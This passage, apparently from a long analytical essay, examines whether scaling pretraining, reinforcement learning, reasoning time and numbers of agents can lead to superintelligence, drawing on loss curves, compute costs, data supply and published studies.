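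Money may run short at around the same time. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and the infrastructure behind it between July and September 2026. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. If Anthropic wants a hundred times as much compute in 3.3 years, and hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, a dollar will buy nearly four times as much compute by then, and Anthropic will have to spend about 26 times as much. That would be around $1 trillion a year, roughly what the whole AI industry now invests, and only enormous revenue could support it.

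The hundredfold increase that Sutskever had in mind therefore looks possible by about 2030, and perhaps a year or two sooner. But a second one at the same pace would raise the annual cost another 26-fold, to about $27 trillion, or about a quarter of what the world economy produces today.

### The supply of text

Sutskever's most concrete objection to more pretraining was that the text will run out. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^28 operations. Extending their figures to a hundred times Grok 4's compute gives about 20 trillion parameters and 420 trillion tokens. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, quotes Epoch AI's estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good text exist and that companies will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032.

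This shortage would do little harm at first. A company with 300 trillion tokens could use the same compute to train a somewhat larger model of 28 trillion parameters, and the DeepMind formula predicts its loss would be only about 0.002 higher. The shortage would do much more harm in the next hundredfold increase. If the text stayed at 300 trillion tokens, extra parameters would bring less than half the improvement that the formula predicts for balanced growth. These estimates are rough because they extend the formula far beyond the models it came from.

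Companies can also train on the same text more than once. In experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on new text, but further passes added less and less. Epoch AI's estimate of the supply already allows for some repetition, so multiplying it by four would count that repetition twice.

Another option is to throw less text away. Developers usually filter out badly written or repetitive pages. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a study which found that filtering helps when compute is small, but that with enough compute the best approach is not to filter at all.

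Synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce, works best when something other than the model can check it. Quill could write a million repairs to faulty programs and keep those that pass the tests. The tests add information Quill did not have by separating its good guesses from its bad ones. No comparable test exists for an essay on managing a difficult colleague.

Models can also learn from the output of a stronger model. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train. Catching up with the best model this way takes less compute, but it doesn't show how the best model can improve once it has used all the human text.

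Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage relatively smoothly by letting models learn from their own actions in simulations and the real world. Developers would then need to gather experience instead of text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks would slow AI progress without stopping it. Even if that conclusion is correct, Sutskever is still partly right, because companies can't buy experience of every job as easily as they buy chips.

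### Methods that need scale to work

Effective compute is simple to calculate if a better method always saves the same proportion of compute. But some algorithms, which researchers call scale-dependent, have an advantage that changes with the amount of compute. The important ones help little in small runs and much more in large ones.

By one estimate, language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions were responsible. They first took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

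They then trained transformers at several sizes and compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it, also trained at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to 2023 levels of compute gave an early transformer, without later improvements, a 352-fold advantage.

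Balancing parameters and data better, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, improved efficiency by another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings, about ten of which came from two changes. In small runs of 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 might improve efficiency by only a factor of 20.

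The exact numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the larger figures depend on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also assigned a fixed gain of 2 to "mixture of experts," a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7 and 20, both growing with compute, which suggests that scale-dependence is, if anything, more common than Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

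When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with more compute. Its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but they don't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers if the advantage over those really is fixed at a factor of two.

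Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this distorts the figures that AI companies use. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then trains a better one in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, and the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the new methods would be 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, when compute has grown only a little, and that scale therefore inflates their figures only slightly. This is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, who compared methods across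 a decade in which compute grew enormously. Companies have not published the measurements needed to test Davidson's guess.

Scale-dependent methods make it hard to separate scaling from research. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in large ones. A researcher with a small computer would see a saving of about 9% and might drop the idea, while a company with a large one would see a saving of 75%. This supports Patel's objection that a laboratory with modest hardware may fail to recognize its best ideas. But the transformer is a weak example of the problem, because it was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny experiments.

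Reinforcement learning may also be scale-dependent. Nobody has measured this cleanly, but Forethought thinks it likely because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward the success. If a small Quill fails all 64 attempts to repair the overtime fault, it learns nothing from them. A Quill with a hundred times the pretraining compute might succeed twice, and training could then build on those two attempts. Its makers could correctly credit the new skill to either the larger training run or the research that produced reinforcement learning.

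## The case that scale leads to superintelligence, and the training record

Some researchers expect scaling to produce superintelligence without the kind of discovery that Sutskever has in mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining loss keeps falling as developers use more compute, data and parameters.
2. Models gain new capabilities as the loss falls.
3. Nothing stops this process when models reach human level.

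If these premises are true, a developer who keeps scaling will eventually build a superintelligence. The premises don't imply a date or an amount of compute, so supporters usually add an estimate of how fast scale is growing.

### Four versions of the argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the best-known version of this argument, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and almost the same design, but it could translate or do sums after seeing a few examples in its input, which nobody had trained it to do. Branwen concluded that once researchers have a network design that scales well and suits almost any kind of data, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of the training data.

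This is because a network first learns the easiest patterns, such as which words are common and which endings go with which verbs, and the errors that remain are harder to remove. In a 2023 conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the next word, a model has to have followed the plot. Branwen argued that these last errors make up a small part of the loss but take the most understanding to remove, so a small drop in loss late in training could bring a large gain in ability. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since some of the last errors involve only trivia.

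Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, described a similar idea in a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis." He said on Patel's podcast in February 2026 that he still held it. In his view, clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical techniques that keep a large training run stable. He counts both predicting text and earning rewards in reinforcement learning as objectives that scale, so a plateau in pretraining would be a serious problem for Branwen's version but not for his. Amodei's list also includes work that Sutskever might call research, such as finding the objective and working out which data are good.

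Leopold Aschenbrenner added dates to this argument by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective compute. He estimated that effective compute grew by roughly five orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he compared the models' improvement to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He expected another three to six orders of magnitude by 2027, about half from more compute and half from better algorithms. He wrote that a second jump of the same size would take models from the high-school student to something like an AI researcher, and that expecting this only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph."

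The trend lines for effective compute have been fairly straight. Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models with children is much weaker, because it treats school ages as a scale with equal steps. GPT-4 knew more law than any high-school student but could not reliably book a flight. Nobody can use such a comparison to predict what another jump in effective compute would add.

The most recent of the four comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki holds that modern AI's many techniques for particular skills are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence of a single thing, a predictor trained on a very large amount of data. He also calls it a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the ideal length of each code is proportional to the model's error on that token. A model with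 a loss of 0.91 could compress a million tokens into about 164 kilobytes, and a model with a loss of 0.76 into about 137. To save the other 27 kilobytes, the better model must have learned regularities that the first one did not.

### Why imitating people need not stop at human level

The third premise seems wrong at first, because a model that learns by predicting what people write might have nothing more to learn once it becomes as good as people.

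The flaw in this objection is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. A chemist who reports the melting point of a new compound only has to copy a number from an instrument. A model that predicts the number before seeing it has to infer something about the compound. A programmer may spend three days finding a fault and then describe it in one sentence, but the model has to predict that sentence from the faulty program alone. Perfect prediction would require abilities that none of the writers had.

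Models passed human level at next-token prediction long ago. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research asked people to guess the next token in passages from the internet, and the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. This shows that performance on the training objective isn't capped at human level. It also weakens the case for superintelligence, because the small GPT-3 gained its advantage on the easy tokens and could do very little besides predict text.

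A model can also outperform the people it imitates by leaving out their mistakes. If a hundred weak chess players face the same position, forty might find the right move while the other sixty split evenly among six different blunders. A model trained on their games learns these proportions. If it always picks the most common move, it plays the position correctly every time, while the average player does so 40% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, which is beginner level, and it played at about 1,500. But when they trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, the model did not clearly surpass them. The method works when people make different mistakes, and it can't help when most of them make the same one or when nobody knows the answer.

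A model's output can also differ from what it could work out. A model that has learned to continue a mediocre essay will continue it in a mediocre way, even if it has the knowledge to do better. Developers have to bring that ability out with further training, which is what Pachocki means by "harnessing".

So training on human text doesn't obviously limit models to human level, but that doesn't show that developers can afford to get far beyond it.

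### GPT-4.5, a test of larger pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had tried the model before release, said that each 0.5 increase in the version number meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the long reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, so it was a fairly direct test of the effect of more pretraining.

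GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, the model that most people were using. OpenAI reported that it scored 71% on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, and 37% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 9%. It also made up facts less often. Karpathy found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

People were disappointed with GPT-4.5 because they could already buy OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier that scored 80% on the science exam and 87% on the mathematics competition. OpenAI charged $150 for a million tokens of GPT-4.5's output and $4.40 for a million of o3-mini's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks." The company withdrew it from its service for software developers that July.

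Tenfold more pretraining brought real gains in GPT-4.5, but for a while a company could get more per dollar from reinforcement learning. The chips of the time also made such a big model slow and expensive to run, which made it harder to give GPT-4.5 reinforcement learning as well. The model became a common example of pretraining reaching its limit, but it is better evidence about costs at the time. We don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had combined the larger pretraining run with that reinforcement learning.

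### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own record of pretraining loss, covering 13 base models (models with no training after pretraining). OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code. The last column gives the geometric average, as before, of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct tokens.

| | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
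|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A 2026 model that produced major mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These losses are much lower than those in DeepMind's formula because code is more predictable than ordinary writing.

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then dropped quickly in 2026, when OpenAI's models also began to solve famous mathematical problems. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a similar burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

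Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures to confirm his view from the year before, that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to get much attention. He is right about 2026, but OpenAI's main models seem to have been on a plateau for the three years before that, and Sutskever was speaking near the end of that period.

METR's analysis dates the change to February 2026, where two straight lines fitted to the trend meet. Their slopes are the rates that Cotra and Denain calculated, 0.022 and then 0.156 a year. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. Techkoll reports that METR's other ways of fitting the trend made the recent fall four to ten times as fast as the earlier one. With so few models after the break, this range seems a better summary than the single ratio of seven between the two slopes.

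Scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown instead. If compute grows fivefold a year, DeepMind's formula implies that the removable part of the loss shrinks by a little over a fifth each year. If that part starts at 0.25, it falls by 0.054 in the first year, 0.042 in the second and 0.033 in the third. A sudden sevenfold acceleration therefore needs another explanation.

### Whether the curve is accurate

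Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration isn't real. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, so a few files that happen to suit a particular model could move the average.

The most specific worry is that a model's average loss per token depends on how the text is split into tokens. The notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* give this as a general weakness of the measure, because a developer can change the score just by changing the vocabulary. OpenAI used one way of splitting text for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4's method splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and the newer method splits it into 290. If GPT-4's average loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss is 273. A newer model that predicts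 the code equally well has the same total, but its average over 290 tokens is 0.94, which makes it look worse.

If OpenAI did not correct for the change of vocabulary, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the long flat stretch looks flatter than it was. A correction would also make GPT-4.5 look better. Suppose the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.65. Starting from GPT-4's loss on the chart, DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of about 0.83 for a model with ten times the compute, so GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is clearly worse than predicted. But if GPT-4's loss was 0.94 in the newer tokens, the prediction is about 0.86, and GPT-4.5 did nearly as well as predicted. The change of vocabulary can't explain the fall in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed it again.

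Another problem is that the test uses only one kind of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 separate domains of English and code because a single average can hide large differences between them. A model may get better at predicting Python programs without getting better at predicting court judgments. Raschka mentions that some pretraining gains come from unexciting work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on its own code would fall faster than the loss on most other text.

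Anthropic's figures are a partial check on OpenAI's, because they come from another company with other data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the discoverers of the 2020 scaling laws, published them on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The comparison makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is a measurement error. It also suggests that the plateau before 2026 had more to do with OpenAI than with pretraining in general.

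### What lower loss brings

The second premise, that lower loss brings new capabilities, has some support in the training record. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete. The main evidence against a tight connection is that models also improved a great deal while loss stayed about the same, as between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2.

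Kaplan grants that loss predicts a model's strength well at the end of pretraining, but loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's capabilities index at about the same loss, while GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this other source of progress. He used reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, which makes their loss measurable, and estimated how quickly the index score rose among models with the same loss. It rose 52% as fast as the score of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture. So lower loss may account for roughly half of the recent progress in these models. Ivanov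 is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, and it might not hold if developers could no longer lower the loss and put all their effort into other methods.

This evidence doesn't refute the second premise, since capabilities can have more than one source. But it means nobody can infer from a new capability that scaling up pretraining caused it.

Even where lower loss helps, it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss, as Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart. Pachocki has at least said in advance what he expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so people will be able to check his prediction.

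Researchers have argued for years about why it is so difficult to predict which abilities a model will gain as it grows. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that many abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, were "emergent," meaning that small models lacked them and larger ones had them, with no gradual improvement from which to forecast the change. If emergence is common, superintelligent abilities could appear with little warning as the loss falls, or fail to appear for a long time.

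Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, which counts as correct only if every digit is right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will get 11% of the answers right. At 90% per digit it gets 35%, at 95% it gets 60%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Gradual improvement on single digits therefore produces a steep rise in the test score.

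This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A company that uses Quill to repair its payroll program needs the whole repair to work, so it cares about the all-or-nothing score. Other evidence suggests that some of the jumps don't depend on the scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, and that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. The threshold still appeared when the researchers used a more gradual score.

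*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model's loss depends only on the probability it gives the correct answer, while its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers listed. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong answer 4%, while a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The larger model has a lower loss because it doubles the probability of the right answer, but it now picks the wrong one. To predict the score, a researcher would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale.

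Extrapolation is much more reliable for loss than for capabilities. Supporters of scaling can reasonably expect loss to fall if developers train larger models well, but they have no comparable formula for predicting whether a model with a given loss could run a company or found a new branch of physics.

### How much of the 2026 fall came from scale

If the fall in OpenAI's loss is mostly real, it could have come from more compute, better methods, or both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would show how far each model departed from a scaling law, but OpenAI has not published how much compute it used.

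The simplest account comes from gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to where METR's lines meet, and gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Since the largest training runs take perhaps three or four months, OpenAI had time to increase scale at least once more, using chips it had been accumulating. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

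A rough calculation with DeepMind's formula supports gw. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a company that made no progress for two years could then use 25 times as much. Going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 17 times the compute if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.50, and about 65 times if it is 0.60. The extra compute is enough by itself in the first case. Two years of better algorithms, at threefold a year, would make the same compute go nine times as far, which is more than enough for the second. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true minimum, and DeepMind fitted its formula to other text, so the calculation shows only that catching up could explain a fall of this size. On the same assumptions, the fall from GPT-4 to the 2026 model is not unusually large for the three and a half years it took, but it is unusual that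 almost all of it came at the end.

Something similar may have happened before with a different method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on Epoch AI's index separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it adopted the large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had adopted a year earlier, though many people credited AI agents that help with research. A company's progress can speed up simply because it has adopted a method already in use elsewhere.

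But catching up also involves research. Brockman credits two years of research for Spud. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks that more efficient use of compute, rather than more total compute, has been a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. AI systems may have made some of those improvements.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied what kind of research makes pretraining more efficient. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because loss would not have been a fair measure across different training texts. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and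 better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other.

Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a fifty-millionth of what Grok 4 took. Patel and Han warn against a simple reading of the result. As with filtering, choosing text carefully may help large models much less than small ones. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. As runs grow, the calculations become unstable, memory runs out, and thousands of chips sit idle until others finish. Much of the research on models has gone into removing these obstacles.

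If that is right, the improvement cannot be divided exactly between scale and research. OpenAI needed research to make a run with 25 times the compute work, and that research would have achieved little without the chips. Sutskever's distinction still matters, because everything gw describes is research within the existing approach, aimed at predicting text better at a larger scale. None of the evidence suggests that the fall in 2026 needed a new way of learning. Sutskever had doubted that more pretraining would transform AI, but OpenAI's models went on to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, with a base model whose average probability for the right token had risen from about 41% to 47%.

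These results are the best recent evidence for the scaling hypothesis, though reinforcement learning and large teams of agents also contributed to them. They come from mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers and where loss had fallen on a test made of code.

### From AGI to superintelligence by scaling

The DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* examines what continued scaling could do after AI reaches the level of the median person. Genewein and colleagues describe a route in which developers keep increasing effective compute, by about tenfold a year, and the systems' abilities rise from that level towards those of large groups of experts. This route doesn't require crossing any special boundary between AGI and superintelligence.

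At that rate, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in five years. DeepMind's older formula implies that this would remove about 82% of the remaining avoidable loss. A model would then be close to the best possible predictor of human text, and each further year of scaling would reduce its loss only slightly.

The rate could also fall. Growth in spending accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the estimate, and if companies stopped increasing their budgets, effective compute would grow only about 4.5-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would then take three years instead of two. Better algorithms account for another factor of 3, which assumes that algorithmic progress continues at its recent pace. Even this route to superintelligence therefore relies on a steady supply of new ideas, though not necessarily a fundamental one.

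The supply of human text is a more basic friction, because it limits what a model can learn as well as how quickly. People have written about how they run laboratories and companies, but they leave out much of what they know, and no text records how to do these things better than anyone has. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to get past this limit by letting models learn from their own actions. If they do, the scaling route will depend less on pretraining loss than on whether learning from practice improves with scale as reliably as learning from text has.

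## Scaling practice, thinking time and numbers of agents

Besides pretraining a model, companies can use compute to give it more practice on tasks that a program grades, let it reason for longer before it answers, or run many copies of it on one problem. A company could increase any of these three a hundredfold, but the returns are very different.

### How little one grade teaches

Suppose Quill writes 20,000 tokens while trying to repair a program, which then passes or fails its tests. If Quill had an even chance of succeeding, the result carries one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. If Quill nearly always fails, another failure provides very little information for training. The average is about 0.12 bits per attempt at a success rate of 1 in 64, and zero if Quill never succeeds.

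Suppose Quill trains on 20,000 tokens of ordinary text instead. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model did not predict, for a total of about 56,000 bits. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) likewise estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because many of the 56,000 bits are about trivia, such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, while the single bit is about exactly what Quill's makers want to improve. But the gap grows as tasks get longer, because an agent that works through two million tokens before the tests run still gets at most one bit. This is one reason for the interest in value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt whether it is going well.

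### Scaling curves for practice

Until recently, developers had no formula for reinforcement learning comparable to the scaling laws for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through it repeatedly. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and at regular intervals the model tried each of those 16 times. The share of successful attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

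R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In one comparison, B was about 2 for the best training recipe. With that value, a model has made 1% of its possible gain after using a tenth of M, and 99% after using ten times M. Another hundredfold increase would add less than 1%.

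Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Their recipe, called ScaleRL, had a ceiling of about 61%, higher than the ceilings of recipes that several AI companies had published. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings.

A ceiling applies only to a particular model, recipe and set of problems. In an early version of the recipe, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it, as did using a bigger model. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Practice therefore seems to work best combined with more pretraining, and a developer who scales up practice alone will reach a limit that a better base model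 would have raised.

A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds instead that the curve usually flattens only late in training, at far more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a simpler formula works, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. Both formulas fit the measured results almost perfectly. Extrapolations to about twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. At a hundred times the compute, the simpler formula predicts steady gains, while the other predicts a plateau. The published experiments are too small to show which is right for the leading companies' models.

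### Practice compared with longer reasoning

Ord studied larger models, using the charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. Using a hundred times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was about half as large, so matching the rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. The chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate, since its score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

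Ord then compared these gains with those from pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute, and earlier research suggests that a thousandfold increase in inference compute would give a similar benefit. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching one such step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

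At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they had been doing so little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used less than 4% as much compute for it as for pretraining. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute gets ten times the practice for about 9% more training compute. But a company that already uses equal compute for both, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested, would have to multiply its total training compute by 5.5 to get ten times the practice. Ord thought one more large increase might be possible with little extra compute. After that, he wrote, the industry may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence."

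Longer reasoning would remain an option, but companies pay for it every time someone uses the model. Ord had earlier calculated that most of the gain from turning a base model into a reasoning model came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, and a smaller part from better use of each token.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's evidence was limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord was estimating slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as the method DeepSeek used. The reply also notes that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of reasoning.

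Epoch AI also thinks the high cost of long reasoning is temporary, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% right in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell less, about threefold in eight months. The reply warns that benchmarks may overstate such savings, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well on them.

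The slowdown that Ord feared had not happened by mid-2026. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150.3 in October 2025, when Ord was writing, to 162.5 in June 2026. That is about 18 points a year, up from about 14 the year before. Ord's cost estimates could still be right, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled, whereas OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in early 2026.

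### The break in 2024

The capabilities index shows the effect of reasoning models more clearly. The best score rose by less than four points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Six months later, OpenAI's o1 scored almost 13 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

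The record shows a sudden jump as well as this steeper slope. But Epoch AI cautions that within a few months developers did more reinforcement learning, used more compute for inference and had their models write out their reasoning, so the index cannot show how much each change contributed.

Ivanov roughly separated the effect of these newer methods from that of pretraining by fitting a formula to 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's index score from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best of these models.

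In this formula, the release date stands for everything that improved over time except the loss. That includes better practice tasks and longer reasoning, but also any tendency to train models on material that resembles the tests. If the estimate holds for the leading companies, one that stopped lowering its pretraining loss would still progress at about half speed. Ord worried that practice would soon become too expensive to sustain even that pace.

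### Many agents on one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to let each try the whole problem independently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred copies have a 63% chance of producing a solution, and a thousand are almost certain to. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, even 10,000 copies have only a 1% chance.

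Running many copies also requires a way to recognize the right answer. If ten of a thousand copies of Quill find the correct repair, the customer's tests can identify it. Without tests, the customer has to choose among a thousand proposals, and the most common one may well be wrong.

Agents can do better than this by dividing a problem into parts and sharing what they find. The speedup then depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of it does, then no matter how many agents there are, they can finish at most ten times as fast as one.

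### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a hard test of the view that more practice, thinking time and agents only make AI more useful. The best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve its famous problems, and a program can check the proofs.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speeds. One official version of the problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, as long as the force is smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that such a flow can develop infinite speeds.

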